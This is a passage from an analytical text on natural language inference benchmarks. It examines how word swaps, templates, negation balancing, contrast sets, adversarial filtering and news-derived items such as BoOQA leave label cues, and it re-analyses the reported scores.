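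All 13 models had been fine-tuned for NLI. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 prompted models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on other tasks. They had a language model rewrite test questions with synonyms. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points. Changing the sentence structure instead, for instance from active to passive, lowered accuracy by 1.64 points. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, the two drops were much closer, at 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for sentence structure.

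Kostić and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on surface word patterns. Their own example suggests another reason for part of the MMLU drop. The question is about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the right answer changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The rewriting model had instructions to keep technical terms but replaced this one, and a psychology student might hesitate over the new wording too. People would have to answer the rewritten questions before anyone could say how much of the 7.72-point drop is due to the models rather than the rewriting.

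The drop barely changed the order of the models on MMLU. The rank correlation between the original and rewritten versions was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. On SQuAD it was 0.93, and on a set of clinical questions 0.89. So a wording cue can raise scores by several points without changing the ranking much. Larger models lost more on MMLU, partly because the smallest models had low scores to begin with. The two weakest scored 13.3% and 25.7% on the original questions, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

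Synonyms are even riskier in an inference test because a slight change of meaning can reverse the label. It is safer to replace names, places and other shared words, and to have people check a sample.

Group scores can't detect a model that answers from the swapped pair alone, because it will give the same answer for John and for Maria and pass every group. When Zgreabăn and colleagues scrambled the letters of the replacement words, the models did better at the strictest thresholds than with real words. Consistency across names only shows that the names don't affect the model's answers. To catch a model that relies on one verb, a group also has to contain items with the same hypothesis verb and different labels.

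### An audit of 400 verb swaps

Suppose a designer has written 400 items from ten affirmative templates, 40 per template. Half are entailments. Of the 200 non-entailments, 170 are entailments in reverse ("went to → drove to") and 30 pair unrelated verbs ("phoned → went to"). The results below are invented.

The designer begins with the reduced-input baselines. Choosing the more common label for each template gets 56% of the items right. With 40 items per template, chance alone would produce about the same score even if the templates carried no cue. When the designer picks the labels on one part of the data and tests them on another, the score is 51%, so the templates seem to be harmless.

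A lookup of the swapped pair in WordNet gets 92%, and most of its errors are gaps in the dictionary. This rules out describing the benchmark as a test of sentence reasoning. The hypothesis-only classifier, tested on items it hasn't trained on, gets 75%. The word counts show how:

| Verb in the hypothesis | Items | Entailments | Non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| went to | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| four other general verbs, 30 items each | 120 | 96 | 24 |
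| 60 more specific verbs, 4 items each | 240 | 70 | 170 |

Answering "yes" for the five general verbs and "no" for the rest gets 34 + 96 + 170 = 300 items right. Only "went to", with a *z*-score of 4.4, is above the threshold of 3.6. If each of the other four general verbs has 24 entailments out of 30, their individual *z*-scores are 3.3, below the threshold, but their pooled *z*-score is 6.6. None of the 60 specific verbs could have reached the threshold alone.

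Next, the designer fine-tunes a small model. It scores 90% on random splits and 89% when each template in turn is held out of training. On lexical splits, where the test verbs don't appear in training, it scores 76% on average over many divisions of the verbs. Lexical splits also leave fewer training items, so the designer trains another model on equally few items that include the test verbs, and it scores 85%. The smaller training set therefore accounts for 5 of the 14 points lost, and the unfamiliar verbs account for the other 9.

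A prompted chat model gets 346 of the 400 items right, or 86.5%. It is right on 282 of the 300 items that the hypothesis-only rule solves and on 64 of the other 100. Compared with the rule, it gains 64 items and loses 18, for a net gain of 46. The model may be relying on general verbs, which would explain the gap between 94% and 64%, but the other 100 items could also be harder.

The designer takes the 130 entailments with a general verb in the hypothesis and replaces each premise verb with an unrelated one. The model wrongly answers "yes" to 26 of the new items, such as whether "John phoned IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA". When the hypothesis has a specific verb instead, as in "John jogged to IKEA", it answers "yes" to only 3. The premises are the same in both sets, so the difference comes from the hypothesis verb.

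The designer then writes nine variants of every original item with new names and places. The model averages 86% accuracy and gets at least nine of the ten versions right in 71% of the groups. That share would be 58% if errors were independent and 86% if the model ignored the names completely, so the names have some influence on the answers.

Finally, the designer forms groups of items that a one-verb rule can't pass. Pairing an item with its reverse isn't enough. The benchmark has the reversed item for 110 of the general-verb entailments, and the model gets both orders right for 98 of these pairs, or 89%. The hypothesis-only rule gets all 110 pairs right, because it says "yes" to "went to" and "no" to "drove to".

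Adding the item with the unrelated premise turns each pair into a group of three. The "went to" hypothesis now appears twice, once with each label, so any rule based only on the hypothesis fails every group. The model gets all three items right in 80 of the 110 groups, or 73%. This figure isn't comparable with its 86.5% on single items, because a model that got 90% of single items right, with independent errors, would also get all three right in 73% of the groups.

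## Balancing and diversifying constructed items

A designer can prevent many of the cues that an audit would find by choosing items whose cues cancel out. Ideally, the swapped pair, either word alone, and the template should each carry no information about the label:

P(label | pair) = P(label | either word) = P(label | template) = P(label).

This is the independence condition. The label must still follow from the complete item, so it has to depend on a combination of the parts. Negation makes this possible because it reverses the direction of entailment:

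| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| John bought a poodle | John bought a dog | yes |
| John bought a dog | John bought a poodle | no |
| John did not buy a poodle | John did not buy a dog | no |
| John did not buy a dog | John did not buy a poodle | yes |

The pair "poodle → dog" has the answer "yes" in one item and "no" in the other, and so does "dog → poodle". Each word also appears equally often with "yes" and "no" in each position, and each template has one "yes" and one "no". A baseline that uses only the word pair therefore scores 50%, as does one that uses only the template.

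A model can still label all four items correctly from the complete hypothesis, without the premise. The hypothesis follows whenever it has a general word without "not" or a specific word with "not". Reversed verb pairs leave the same cue. Adding negation doesn't remove it, but tests that count words and frames separately no longer detect it. The designer can remove the cue by using "dog" in every hypothesis and "poodle" or "animal" in the premises. "John bought a dog" then follows from "John bought a poodle" but not from "John bought an animal", and the negated versions have the opposite answers. The premise alone now determines the label, so the designer also needs a premise-only baseline.

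### MoNLI

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts built a benchmark called MoNLI on this idea. They took random sentences from SNLI, chose a noun in each, and looked up its hypernyms and hyponyms in WordNet. They kept a replacement only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and produced a natural sentence. Each swap gave two items, one in each direction, so exactly half of the labels are entailment and half are neutral. They built the items by hand, correcting errors in the original sentences.

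The models were first tested after training only on SNLI. They were then trained further on 1,002 of the 1,202 negated items and tested on the other 200, which shared no swapped words with the training items.

| Model | SNLI | Plain items | Negated items | SNLI, after further training | Negated items, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
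| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

BERT applied the correct relations between the swapped words as if "not" weren't there. It would have scored very well on a benchmark with only plain items, but it averages 53% over both halves of MoNLI, about what someone would score by judging every item from the swapped words alone.

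Models trained on SNLI had little chance to learn about negation, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the results.

Geiger and colleagues take the scores after further training as weak evidence that the models learned to reverse word relations in general. Their caution is justified, because every item in this training and test data is negated, so a model could learn to reverse its answers without detecting "not". CBOW scored 95.5% even though it only adds up word embeddings and can't represent which part of a sentence "not" applies to. In these items, the answer is also always "neutral" when the hypothesis contains a general word, so a model could succeed by recognizing general words. The test items contain only six general words, and "dog" and "building" account for 152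 of the 200 items.

BERT without any pretraining still scored 62.3%, which the researchers attribute to artifacts in the dataset. ESIM without pretrained embeddings scored 35.5%, about as far below chance as BERT was above it. Because the test has so few general words, either result could be partly luck.

The researchers also tested whether BERT internally represents the relation between the swapped words. They copied the internal vector for the hypothesis's swapped word from one item into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should if the vector held that relation. After about seven million exchanges, they found four groups of items in which every exchange had the predicted effect. The largest group had only 98 of the 2,678 items, which is why the paper's title includes the word "partially".

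### Two negations

MoNLI's plain and negated halves use different sentences, so a word pair may occur in only one of them. The independence condition then holds for hypernyms and hyponyms in general but not for every pair. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by expanding each of the 1,202 negated items into a set of six. All six use the same swap but differ in how many negations they contain and whether those negations apply to the swapped word.

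In the table, the hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". The scores cover all items of each type, including those with the reverse swap. DeBERTa is a pretrained model fine-tuned on three NLI datasets, and the InstructGPT column shows scores from the best of 12 prompts.

| Premise | Does it follow? | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, after MoNLI training | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | no | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
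| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | no | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97% |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | no | 81.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | no | 91.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | yes | 5.0% | 100% | 69% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the event was not important | yes | 5.0% | 100% | 43% |

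Training on MoNLI taught DeBERTa to reverse the answer when a negation applies to the swapped word, and mostly to ignore negations elsewhere in the sentence. But it didn't learn that two negations cancel out. Its score on double-negation items fell from 91.0% before this training to 8.9% after, and the earlier score probably came from ignoring both negations. MoNLI has no double negations, so its test items couldn't reveal this failure. After training on ScoNe as well, DeBERTa scored 100% on all six item types.

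ScoNe is also imbalanced. In four of its six types, the answer is the same as it would be without any negation, so a model that ignores negation scores about 67%. InstructGPT scores 82% overall, only about 15 points higher. If those four types together counted as much as the other two, InstructGPT would score 76% and the model that ignores negation would score 50%.

Newer small models do no better on ScoNe than a model that ignored negation would. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) tested Llama 3.2 models on both benchmarks without solved examples. The 3B model scored 48.5% on MoNLI's negated items and 53.4% on ScoNe. Training it to predict whether the next sentence of a text contains a negation raised its ScoNe score to as much as 64.4%, still below the 67% that ignoring negation would score. The same kind of training raised RoBERTa-large from 6.0% to 21.5% on the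 negated MoNLI items. Tan and Blanco describe this as an improvement of more than 200%, but 21.5% is still far below the 50% expected by chance on a balanced test with two labels.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test that crosses affirmative and negated versions of the same event. The claim "John visited PlaceA" is true if the premise is the same sentence and false if the premise is "John did not visit PlaceA". The answers are reversed when the claim is negated, so neither sentence alone reveals the label. Qwen3-8B answered almost all of these items correctly. Of seven open models, three scored above 85% on all of the study's tests, while the other four scored below 60% when the two sentences described different events.

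Doan and colleagues' items don't involve a hypernym, so the model never has to combine a word relation with a negation. A program could also solve them by comparing the sentences as text, answering "true" if the sentences match exactly, "false" if they differ only in the negation, and "unknown" otherwise.

The nearest evidence on frontier models comes from logic programs. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) report that two frontier models scored 100% on their main set of constructed negation problems. The strongest open models scored between 59% and 74%, depending on which formal definition of negation the problem used. Models that can solve these problems would probably handle the negation in "did not buy a dog", but MoNLI items also depend on unstated facts, such as that poodles are dogs, whereas logic programs state their rules.

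### Scoring twins together

Balanced items are more useful when they are scored as a group. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a commonsense test from 2012, has 273 examples, nearly all in pairs called twins. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large," where the task is to decide what "it" refers to. In the twin, "large" becomes "small" and the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. *WinoGrande* (2019) describes a much larger set of the same kind, written by crowd workers.

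The usual score counts each sentence separately, so a model that always chooses the trophy gets half of the points. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, instead gave credit only when a model got both twins right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. They tested RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning it on WinoGrande:

| Test set | Pairs | Single sentences | Both twins right |
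|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 136 | 89.71% | 79.41% |
| WinoGrande development set | 284 | 71.49% | 58.45% |

A drop is inevitable unless a model's mistakes always come in pairs, so the 10 and 13 points don't measure artifacts. The two scores can, however, show what kind of mistakes the model made. If *s* is the single-sentence score and *g* the group score, the share of pairs with exactly one right answer is

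2(*s* − *g*).

The correct answer changes between twins, so a model that gets exactly one right has chosen the same answer both times. RoBERTa did this in 21% of the Winograd pairs and 26% of the WinoGrande pairs. It never got both Winograd twins wrong, so all its errors in that set came from keeping the same answer when the key word changed.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that hadn't been fine-tuned on the task. They replaced "it" with the correct noun, hid the key word, and had the model choose between "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large scored 54.86% on single sentences and 12.50% on pairs. The researchers call results like this random, but random guessing would get about 25% of the pairs right. By the formula above, RoBERTa chose the same word for both twins in about 85% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

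Group scoring doesn't help when a cue works on both twins. To look for such cues, the researchers deleted the two candidate nouns, leaving text such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa still got both twins right in 40.35% of the Winograd pairs and 31.05% of the WinoGrande pairs. The Winograd figure is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the WinoGrande figure is close enough to 25% that luck could explain some of the difference.

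The same limit applies to the poodle items. A model that ignores "not" fails every group of four, but a model can pass them all by combining "not" with how general the hypothesis word is.

### Learning the test set instead of the skill

DeBERTa's failure on double negation after MoNLI training is an example of a wider problem with inoculation. In this method, Liu, Schwartz and Smith fine-tune a model on a few items from a test it fails. If the model then scores higher on that test, they take this as a sign of a blind spot in the original training data, not a weakness in the model. If its score on the original dataset's test set falls sharply, the model may have overfitted to the new items.

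A higher score doesn't show whether the model has learned the skill or just the way those items are made. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, separated the two by changing one property at a time between training and test. They studied BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on two kinds of inference:

- **Dative alternation:** "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him".
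- **Numbers:** "The shop sold 6 lamps" entails "The shop sold more than 4 lamps".

The number items are close to word swaps, because the premise and hypothesis differ only in the numerical phrase.

The researchers made 28 dative templates and 30 number templates from MultiNLI sentences. They replaced at least four parts of each sentence with slots, and crowd workers wrote six fillers for each slot, each at most one word longer or shorter than the text it replaced. Combining the fillers produced about 91,000 dative items and 602,000 number items. The templates have three levels of complexity, based on sentence length and how deeply the key phrase is embedded in the sentence structure. Simple sentences have fewer than 16 words, and complex ones have more than 25.

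Before any extra training, BERT scored 50.78% on the datives and 39.77% on the number items. On the datives, it labeled 99.92% of the entailments correctly but only 2.25% of the contradictions. In one contradiction, the allies promise to lend Italy some land in the premise, and the hypothesis is "The allies have promised to lend Italy". The two sentences share almost all their words, so BERT labeled the pair "entailment".

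Ordinary inoculation appeared to solve both problems, even though the training and test items came from different templates. After training on 4,000 dative items, BERT got about 90% of the contradictions right. It needed more training on the number items, but was nearly perfect after 100,000 of them. By the original reasoning, both failures came from gaps in MultiNLI. However, accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2% after the dative training and by up to 6.5% after the number training.

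The controlled splits gave a different picture:

| Skill | Change between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datives | simple sentences → complex sentences | clearly worse than training on complex sentences |
| Datives | complex sentences → simple sentences | good |
| Datives | a new main verb in the same templates | about the same as with the familiar verb |
| Numbers | simpler or more complex sentences | gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 items |
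| Numbers | 30–49 → 60–79 or 200–299 | below 70%, even after 20,000 items |

BERT could apply the dative pattern to new verbs, but it needed complex training sentences to find the pattern in complex test sentences. With numbers, accuracy depended heavily on the range and hardly at all on the sentence. Accuracy on unfamiliar ranges stopped improving, and the curve for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 was much the same as the curve for 200–299.

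Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorized which number in a pair is larger, and conclude that the model has an inherent weakness. Memorization was certainly possible in the narrow range, because the numbers from 30 to 49 form only 190 different pairs and 20,000 items can cover each pair many times.

The wider experiment makes it less certain that BERT has an inherent weakness. BERT was nearly perfect on the test items, although its 100,000 training items could include at most about a fifth of the almost half a million pairs that the numbers from 2 to 999 form. Unless the numbers were concentrated in a small part of that range, BERT must have correctly compared many pairs it had not seen in training. It may have learned an order for the numbers in its training data, which would not help with new numbers. In that case, training on a wider variety of numbers would help, but only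 within the range those numbers covered.

The equivalent for a word-swap benchmark is to hold out each property in turn. MoNLI held out the swapped words but used "not" throughout, and had only single negations in its further training and test data. DeBERTa later failed on the property that MoNLI had left untested.

### Contrast sets

ScoNe's groups of six are contrast sets. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a collection of items close to an existing test item, with their correct labels. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. Experts usually write the new items by making small changes that often reverse the correct answer. The approach can repair an existing benchmark because the new items test whether a model that gets the original right still answers correctly after a meaningful change.

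Writing contrasting items takes considerable work. Adding one for each of 1,000 test items doubles the size of the benchmark, and someone has to check that every edit has the intended effect on the label. Templates reduce this work but make the items less varied.

Contrast sets also reflect what their authors thought to change, and someone who hasn't thought of a cue is unlikely to write an item that would expose it. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) objects that dataset makers must decide in advance how to alter the items. Geiger and Potts worked on both MoNLI and ScoNe, but double negation appeared only in ScoNe, three years after MoNLI.

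### Adversarial filtering

An algorithm called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, tries to remove cues that nobody has identified. It discards items that a simple classifier finds too easy. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applies it to questions about the order of events, in four steps:

1. A pretrained model turns each item into an embedding.
2. A linear classifier trains on a random subset of the embeddings and predicts the labels of the rest.
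3. This repeats 20 times with new subsets, and each item gets the score

   score = number of correct predictions / number of predictions.

4. Items with a score above 0.8 are removed.

WinoGrande introduced the algorithm to filter its own data. The paper fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of about 53,000 items, used it to compute embeddings for the other 47,000, and discarded the 6,000.

The main objection is that the result depends on the filtering model. AFLite removes what a linear classifier can find in RoBERTa's embeddings, and another model may represent the same sentences differently and find other cues. A linear classifier also can't learn a rule that combines two features, such as negation and word generality, unless the embedding already represents the combination. Elazar and colleagues credit AFLite with WinoGrande's lower scores on the nonsense versions, but it seems to have missed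 something, given the 31.05%.

Filtering can also undo balancing. Many items in WinoGrande's development set have no twin, probably because the filter removed one sentence of the pair. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the full set of 1,267 items and 71.49% on the 568 with a twin, which implies about 84% on the rest. The filter was meant to remove easy items, but the items left without a twin to test the model's answer were easier for RoBERTa than the paired ones.

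Many of the easy items in a word-swap benchmark are sound, such as those that swap "hot" for "cold". AFLite tends to remove these and keep mislabeled items, because a good classifier's answer rarely matches a wrong label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and AFLite removes 600 items, all correctly labeled. The share of wrong labels then rises from 5% to 12.5%. Models would score lower as a result, which would look like evidence that the test had become harder.

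### What balancing costs

Balancing removes only the cues the designer has thought of, and it can create new ones. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) describes a dataset that began with 559 "yes" answers, 85 "no" and 104 "unknown". Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. To get more "unknown" items, the researchers replaced phrases with more specific ones or added details, as in "person with a red hat" for "person". GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only those judged natural. This is a sensible way to balance the labels, but if added details appear mainly in the hypotheses of "unknown" items, a model can use them as a cue, so the "yes" items need similar details.

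Using negation for balance also tests whether a model can handle negation, so a model may know that poodles are dogs and still get the negated item wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids this problem by including prompts without negation for both "yes" and "no" answers, then adding negated versions in several forms. The results can then show whether a model fails at the inference itself or only when the question is negated.

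Scores also vary with the form of the negation. On a reading test used by Tan and Blanco, Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.4% on questions involving prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", 60.5% for single words such as "not", and 67.5% for phrases such as "no longer". The passages also differ, so the form may not explain the whole gap, but a benchmark that uses only "not" can't support a claim about negation in general.

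Carefully balanced sentences can sound very unnatural. One of ScoNe's example items describes "a not so tall person reading a paper" who is "not currently sitting inside a casino". To test whether such wording contributed to InstructGPT's errors, She et al. wrote 74 sets of three short stories for it to continue. Its continuations made sense 92% of the time without solved examples and 95% with them. When a single negation applied to the key phrase, the score with examples was 100%, compared with 69% on the matching inference items. Continuing a story is a different task from judging an inference, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

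Unnatural wording can also make a benchmark seem to contain fewer exploitable cues than it does. One WinoGrande item reads "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property", and the model has to decide which property was harder. Elazar and colleagues suggest that sentences like this may be one reason their nonsense versions scored close to chance. A model that has rarely seen such language may fail to use a cue, and fine-tuning on more such sentences could teach it to use that cue.

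## Drawing items from real text

A benchmark can avoid such odd wording by using sentences that people wrote for other purposes. News reports and research papers contain thousands of different sentence frames and use words at ordinary frequencies. If people then judge each pair of sentences, the labels no longer follow from a rule such as "antonym means contradiction". A model can't raise its score by learning that rule or memorizing a few templates.

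Drawing items from real text can weaken the frequency cue but doesn't remove it. Cheng and colleagues found a weak version of the cue even in MultiNLI, which takes its premises from sources such as travel guides and conversations.

Linking phrases can also show how sentences relate. In *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025) took both sentences of each pair from papers in psychology, engineering and public health. A program found sentences that began with a linking phrase and paired each with the sentence before it. It labeled the pair "contrasting" if the phrase was "However" and "reasoning" if it was "Therefore", then deleted the phrase. Models fine-tuned on similar pairs from computer science papers reached an F1 of about 78% when given both sentences, and 55% to 57% when given only the second.

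Shaik and colleagues take the drop as evidence that their dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. But the dataset has four equally common labels, so guessing would score about 25%. A sentence that ends with "has not been explored" reads like the second half of a contrast even without its "However". This cue comes from how people write papers, since the scientists weren't writing to fit a label, and it carried over from one field to another.

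### How BoOQA turns news into test items

Tianyi Li and colleagues built BoOQA after finding the hypothesis cue in Levy/Holt's directional subset. As *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* explains, the benchmark still swaps verbs, but it tests them against real news. The English version starts from 7.8 million articles published between 2007 and 2017, and a program does the rest:

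1. It divides the articles into windows of three days.
2. It reduces their sentences to short statements with two arguments, such as "John goes to IKEA".
3. In each window, it looks for pairs of arguments that appear together in at least 15 articles and with at least 15 different predicates. Other articles are then likely to support any one statement about them.
4. It takes some of these statements as true items and hides the sentences they came from.
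5. It makes false items by replacing part of the predicate with a WordNet hyponym, so that "goes to" becomes "drives to". The new predicate has to occur with at least 30 different argument pairs somewhere in the corpus. Neither it nor its synonyms may occur with the same two arguments in that window.

To answer an item, a system collects the other statements about the same arguments from the window. It scores how strongly each one entails the item and keeps the highest score. The English test set has 21,773 true statements and 36,755 false ones.

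The direction of entailment matters when the verb in the evidence is more specific than the verb in one statement and less specific than the verb in the other. Suppose the true statement is that protesters went to the palace, the false one is that they marched there, and another article reports that they walked there. Walking is related to both going and marching, so a similarity measure can't distinguish the two statements. A directional measure can, because walking entails going but not marching.

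### Scores on BoOQA

The scores below are normalized AUC on the English test set, where random guessing gets 0%. The last row shows a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on part of BoOQA's development data without any news as evidence.

| System | Labeled training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, similarity of statements | none | 15.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | Levy/Holt, directional subset | 15.1% |
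| RoBERTa-base | Levy/Holt, symmetric subset | 25.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | Levy/Holt, full set | 25.6% |
| RoBERTa-base, order of statements hidden | Levy/Holt, full set | 26.2% |
| Entailment graph (BInc) | none | 29.8% |
| Entailment graph (CNCE) | none | 34.5% |
| Hypothesis-only classifier | BoOQA | 51.0% |

Leaving the directional items out of RoBERTa's training lowered its score by only half a point, and hiding which statement was the premise didn't lower it at all. Li and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa doesn't learn directional inference from directional examples.

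The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Only 502 of the 4,372 training items were directional, so leaving them out was a small change. High scores on BoOQA may also depend less on recognizing the direction of an inference than its design suggests. Li and colleagues argue that a system must recognize direction to reach high precision, where the entailment graphs did best. But the graphs had learned from news text, while RoBERTa had learned from Levy/Holt's questions and answers. The BInc graph's score combines a directional measure with a symmetric one, so running the symmetric measure alone would show how much direction contributes.

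### Rarer verbs

BoOQA's false statements are still verb swaps, always from a general predicate to a more specific one, which is usually rarer. Li and colleagues knew that this could reveal the answer, because it had done so in the dataset they were building on. *Multivalent Entailment Graphs for Question Answering* (McKenna, Guillou and colleagues, 2021) had introduced that dataset, with its three-day windows and hyponym swaps. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 78.3% on it.

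For BoOQA, Li and colleagues required false predicates to be as widely used as true ones. They also sampled the false statements to match the frequencies of the whole pool of true statements. The match is imperfect because each true statement is sampled with its false versions, and the true statements sampled this way are generally more frequent than those in the whole pool. The hypothesis-only score fell to 51.0%, but this is still higher than the score of any system that used news text, and slightly above the 48.9% that had been seen as a weakness of Levy/Holt's directional subset. In the Chinese version, the hypothesis-only classifier reached 84.2%.

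Li and colleagues accept that the cue exists and consider it harmless as long as nobody trains on similar items. They cite hypothesis-only classifiers trained on Levy/Holt, which scored at most 2.8% on English BoOQA. That is reassuring for models fine-tuned on Levy/Holt, but a prompted model could still favor common verbs because of its pretraining.

If the classifier had learned from Levy/Holt to answer "yes" to general verbs, some of that habit should have carried over to BoOQA, where every true statement is more general than its false versions. But the classifier trained on the directional subset scored 1.1%. It may have learned particular predicates instead, or the frequency matching in BoOQA may have hidden most of the difference.

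### Unreported events

BoOQA treats a statement as false if the news in that window doesn't contain it. This assumes that newspapers report all known facts, but a reporter writing about a minister's trip to Paris doesn't need to mention that the minister flew.

Many true statements go unreported without making an item faulty. If nothing in the window shows how the minister traveled, a system is right to reject "The minister flew to Paris" because it doesn't follow from the evidence. An item is faulty when the other articles entail the supposedly false statement, because a system then loses credit for a correct inference.

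Li and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, and they say there is no straightforward way to check the labels against so much news. They checked only whether the statements made sense. In English, 86 of 100 true statements and 87 of 100 false ones did. The similar rates suggest that bad wording doesn't reveal the label here, although it did in the FN+ dataset.

The earlier study offers better evidence. McKenna and colleagues examined 300 cases in which their models had accepted a false statement, 100 from each of three models. In 17%, 9% and 32% of the cases, the statement was true given the text. The 32% was for inferences between predicates with two arguments, the only kind BoOQA uses. In one case, profits fell in the first quarter according to the text, and the supposedly false statement was that they declined. The percentages are shares of the models' errors, so the rate among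 all false statements could be much lower. BoOQA's check for synonyms should also catch "decline", but it might not catch another example from the study, in which the Yankees "overwhelm" the Mariners and therefore "prevail".

In the earlier dataset, the program discarded 76.8% of its proposed false statements because they never occurred in the corpus, and only 0.1% because they occurred in the same window. The "false" labels therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption about what newspapers report.

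### Templates and natural sentences compared

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested how much the source of the sentences affects scores. Sixteen models, including BERT, RoBERTa and several biomedical models, filled in a missing word or name, a task that tests recall of facts rather than inference. Two of the datasets, Google-RE and T-REx, have both templated prompts and Wikipedia sentences that state the same facts.

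The models did better on the natural sentences than on the templates. Their average accuracy was 9.4% on Google-RE's Wikipedia sentences and 2.5% on its templates. On T-REx, it was 21% and 11%. The paper's text reports a drop of 42 points for BERT-large on T-REx, but its results table shows a drop of 26 points, from 56% to 30%.

Scores also varied between the three Google-RE templates. Shaier and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among a model's ten best guesses. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 8.9% for a name followed by "(born ___)", 0.0% for "was born in ___" and 0.03% for "died in ___". The templates ask for different facts, however, so the wording may not explain the gap. The figures are also inconsistent with the reported average of 9.1% for the whole templated set, because an average can't be higher than all of its parts.

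Natural sentences can contain extra hints. The template for the singer Tan Jiexi gives only the name and "born", while the Wikipedia sentence has "December 2" just before the blank, so the answer has to be a year. BERT was also trained on Wikipedia, so it may have seen the same sentence. The higher scores on natural text therefore don't show that templates understate the models' knowledge.

The models' rankings also changed, though mostly among the weak ones. BERT-large and BERT-base came first and second on both versions of Google-RE. With templates, Bioformer, a biomedical model, fell from 7th place to 15th, and RoBERTa-base rose from 12th to 7th. But Bioformer got only about 6 of the 6,110 templated prompts right and the ninth-place model got about 26, a difference too small to rank them reliably.

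### Real premises with constructed hypotheses

Some recent inference sets take only the premise from real text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) used this method to test models on constructions, grammatical patterns that have their own meaning. For example, "He hammered the metal flat" means that the hammering made the metal flat, although no single word in it means "cause".

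The researchers made 435 items by taking premises from a corpus of real examples and using templates to write hypotheses such as "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat." They made another 99 items from sentences with the same grammatical form but a different meaning. For example, "I bought the apples fresh" has the same form as a premise about hammering metal flat, but buying the apples didn't make them fresh.

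| | Common constructions | Same form, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

A model that relies on the sentence frame will treat the apples like the metal. GPT-4o's accuracy was lower on all five constructions in the harder set, so a single unusual construction doesn't explain the drop.

The size of the gap between people and models is less certain. The figures for people are rates of agreement between the paper's own authors, who knew what the items were for. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only a subset of the items because of cost. Some labels are also debatable. GPT-4o lost credit for answering "contradiction" when the hypothesis was that the apples were "completely fresh" before the purchase. The official label is entailment, but "completely" isn't in the premise, so a careful reader might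 choose neutral. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) reports a similar drop, from 88% accuracy on naturalistic items to 64% on adversarial ones. It also reports a gain of up to 9% from fine-tuning.

### Disputed labels, lost control and remembered text

People often disagree about what follows from a real sentence. *From Form to Function* (Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025) used premises from the same corpus as Scivetti and colleagues, but one author wrote the 1,500 hypotheses freely over the course of a year. Other authors labeled 441 of the items and agreed with the original labels only 71% to 80% of the time. Agreement reached 89% after a second author reworded the disputed hypotheses.

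*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) took its premises from abstracts in a mathematics journal. Only 432 of about 3,000 sentences were of a suitable length and had little mathematical notation. Even with this technical text, the people who wrote the hypotheses disagreed about the labels.

Freely written hypotheses can also fail to test the intended skill. In one item from Bonial and colleagues, the premise is that 23 people "frantically scrambled" to the rear of a submarine, and the hypothesis is that they were calm there. A model can label this a contradiction from "frantically" and "calm" without understanding the construction, which describes movement. Such items may help explain why GPT-3.5 scored 74% on the free hypotheses and 60% on the templated ones. Scivetti and colleagues take the higher score on free hypotheses as a sign that their templates don't give away the answers, but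 the free hypotheses may just contain more clues.

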